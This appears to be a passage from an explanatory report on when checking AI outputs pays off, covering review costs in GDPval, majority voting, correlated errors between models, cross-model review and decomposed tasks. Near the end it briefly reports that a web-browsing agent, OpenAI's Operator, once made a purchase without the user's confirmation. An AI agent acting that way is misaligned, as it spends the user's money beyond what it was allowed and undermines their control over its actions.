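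Arithmetic can reduce the work of such a check. On an invoice, for instance, the total should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. A program can test this, but it will miss two errors that cancel out, or a correct number with the wrong currency. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also warns that a failed test may reflect a mistake in the original document.

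*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) argues that a tool whose outputs all need full review is worth using only if checking an output takes much less work than producing it. Advice on a takeover is the hardest case to check, because a reviewer would have to repeat much of the analysis to find a bad assumption or a missing risk. A director could still use the output as a list of points to investigate, but should not base the decision on it.

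Better-designed outputs can reduce how much a person has to check. Ahuja tested four models on document work from financial services and calculated how much of the output a person had to review to keep remaining errors below 1 percent. Without a stated confidence, the person had to review all of it. When the models cited their sources and stated their confidence, the share fell to 49 percent. Having the models recheck their own work lowered it to 44 percent, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and didn't improve accuracy. These reductions weren't fully dependable, since errors stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20 cases with citations and confidence, and in 16 of 20 with the recheck.

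### Review time in GDPval

Reviewing long professional documents can use up most of the time that a model saves. In GDPval, the comparison of models with human professionals, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this for an expert who requests a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

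Here w is the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred its work to a human expert's. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and has a win rate of 39 percent, so the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is a 1.12-fold speed-up, although GPT-5 alone is about 90 times as fast as the expert. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5 percent of comparisons, the expert would take longer than working without a model. On these figures, a model as fast as GPT-5 saves time only if it wins more than 113.5/404, or 28 percent, of comparisons.

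If the expert keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough, the estimated speed-up for GPT-5 rises to 1.39-fold. This assumes that every new draft has the same 39 percent chance of success. If GPT-5 always fails on some tasks, the expert will never get an acceptable draft for them and should stop after one or two attempts.

The single-attempt estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because an expert can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. Lijo calculates that if repairs took no time, the speed-up would be 3.56-fold. It can't be higher while the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every draft.

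The GDPval estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. They show GPT-5 saving about $54 per task with one attempt. If 1.8 percent of its outputs contain a catastrophic error, as estimated earlier, and reviewers miss 30 percent of those, an average loss of $10,000 per missed error would cancel the saving. The estimates also leave out mistakes in the expert's own work, and counting those would make the model look better by comparison.

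### What a vote removes

Users can also lower p itself. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. If each attempt is right 80 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With 11 attempts, this rises to 99 percent. But if the model is right only 40 percent of the time on a question and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the majority of three attempts is right 35 percent of the time, and the majority of 11 only 25 percent.

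The effect on a whole test depends on its mix of questions. If 90 questions in 100 are of the first kind and 10 are of the second, a single attempt at each gives an accuracy of 76 percent. With enough votes, accuracy approaches 90 percent because voting removes random errors, but the model gets the 10 questions of the second kind wrong practically every time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the "modal ceiling", since accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

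In some tests, repeated errors outweigh random ones, and voting lowers accuracy. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a vote among three Gemini runs scored 77.4 percent on questions about videos, compared with 78.5 percent for a single run. Two or more runs often misread a scene in the same way. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science problems and found that voting made a correct answer less likely on most of the problems. Neither the level of agreement nor the models' token probabilities reliably predicted which problems these were.

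Agreement between answers may also be weaker evidence of correctness when a model reasons through intermediate steps. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with this reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

### Asking a second model

A different model often shares the first one's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, which had more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same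 company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors when models are more accurate. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so people who answer incorrectly would probably choose the same option more often than chance too. Whatever the cause, agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

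Suppose two models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and a company accepts an answer only when they agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 questions. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, the company would accept about six wrong answers. If instead half of each model's errors fell on the same questions, both would be wrong on 50, and at the same rate of agreement the company would accept about 30 wrong answers.

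Combining answers from several models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

Combining different models is more useful for finding errors than for voting on answers, because only one model has to find a given error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and running the same model again found no more. Several general-purpose models together found 91, and adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement about which measures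 the researchers had collected.

More findings also mean more false alarms, which take time to dismiss and so raise c. The best system made about 51 comments per paper, and Litvak didn't measure how many were correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The tool found 60 percent of planted errors, and human researchers confirmed 83 percent of the mistakes it reported.

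A second model used to check an output should preferably come from a different family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained little from checking their own solutions. Stronger models were worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those from other families.

### Automatic tests and smaller steps

An automatic test, such as the tests programmers run on generated code, isn't affected by the model's misunderstandings and takes almost no effort to rerun. Even simple tests can help. *VReAct* (2026) reports a small pilot study in which ordinary program code made eight of the nine corrections to an agent's work, without extra calls to a model. But a program can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing in a situation they don't cover.

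Splitting up a task makes it easier to test. According to *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026), a model verifying a whole complex answer at once often makes about as many errors as the model that produced it. Questions about single claims, such as whether a cited page contains a certain number, are easier to answer.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested an extreme case of this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models did well with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

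The researchers used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and made a separate request for every move. Each request contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so the model didn't have to read a long history that might contain mistakes. The software kept asking for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability s, and all wrong answers are the same, the chance of choosing the right move with a lead of k votes is

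1 / (1 + ((1 − s)/s)ᵏ)

Suppose each answer has a 99.9 percent chance of giving the correct move. Without voting, the chance of completing all the moves is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

Repeated errors could still have ruined the result, so the software discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

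Meyerson and colleagues' experiment shows that a model with a noticeable error rate can complete a very long task without a mistake, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers supplied a correct strategy for a puzzle that a short conventional program can solve. Each move had one right answer, so the software could count matching answers as votes. A consultant's report, by contrast, has no agreed division into steps, and two good versions of a paragraph rarely match. The researchers acknowledge that some important tasks may be impossible to divide into such steps.

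### Use without a reviewer

Human review can remove most errors when they are common. *For the Record*, a review of dictation software in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. If the software had filed the notes without review, the errors would have gone into patients' records. In a separate simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

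An agent that works unattended has no such protection, so its expected loss is the full p × L for every action. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A company that wants to approve every payment should therefore use separate software to block payments until someone approves them, rather than rely on instructions to the agent.

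Reviewing every action would remove much of the benefit of an agent, but a company can apply the checking rule to each kind of action separately. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 2 percent of the refunds it issues, and a $2 check finds 70 percent of those mistakes. If a mistake costs the full refund, a check prevents an average loss of 70 cents on a $50 refund and $14 on a $1,000 refund. The break-even point is about $143, so the company could let the agent handle smaller refunds alone and send larger ones to staff.

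Before the company removes the reviewer, it needs evidence that the error rate is low enough. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 0.85 percent. By the rule of three, the company would need about 350 checked drafts in a row without an error to show that the rate is that low. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends a separate limit for each kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount or account number.

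The company also stops learning about new errors once nobody reads the outputs. It can avoid this by still checking a random sample, even when checking isn't worthwhile for any single output. If staff checked 20 outputs a day and the failure rate rose to 5 percent, they would see about one error a day and could start reviewing everything again.
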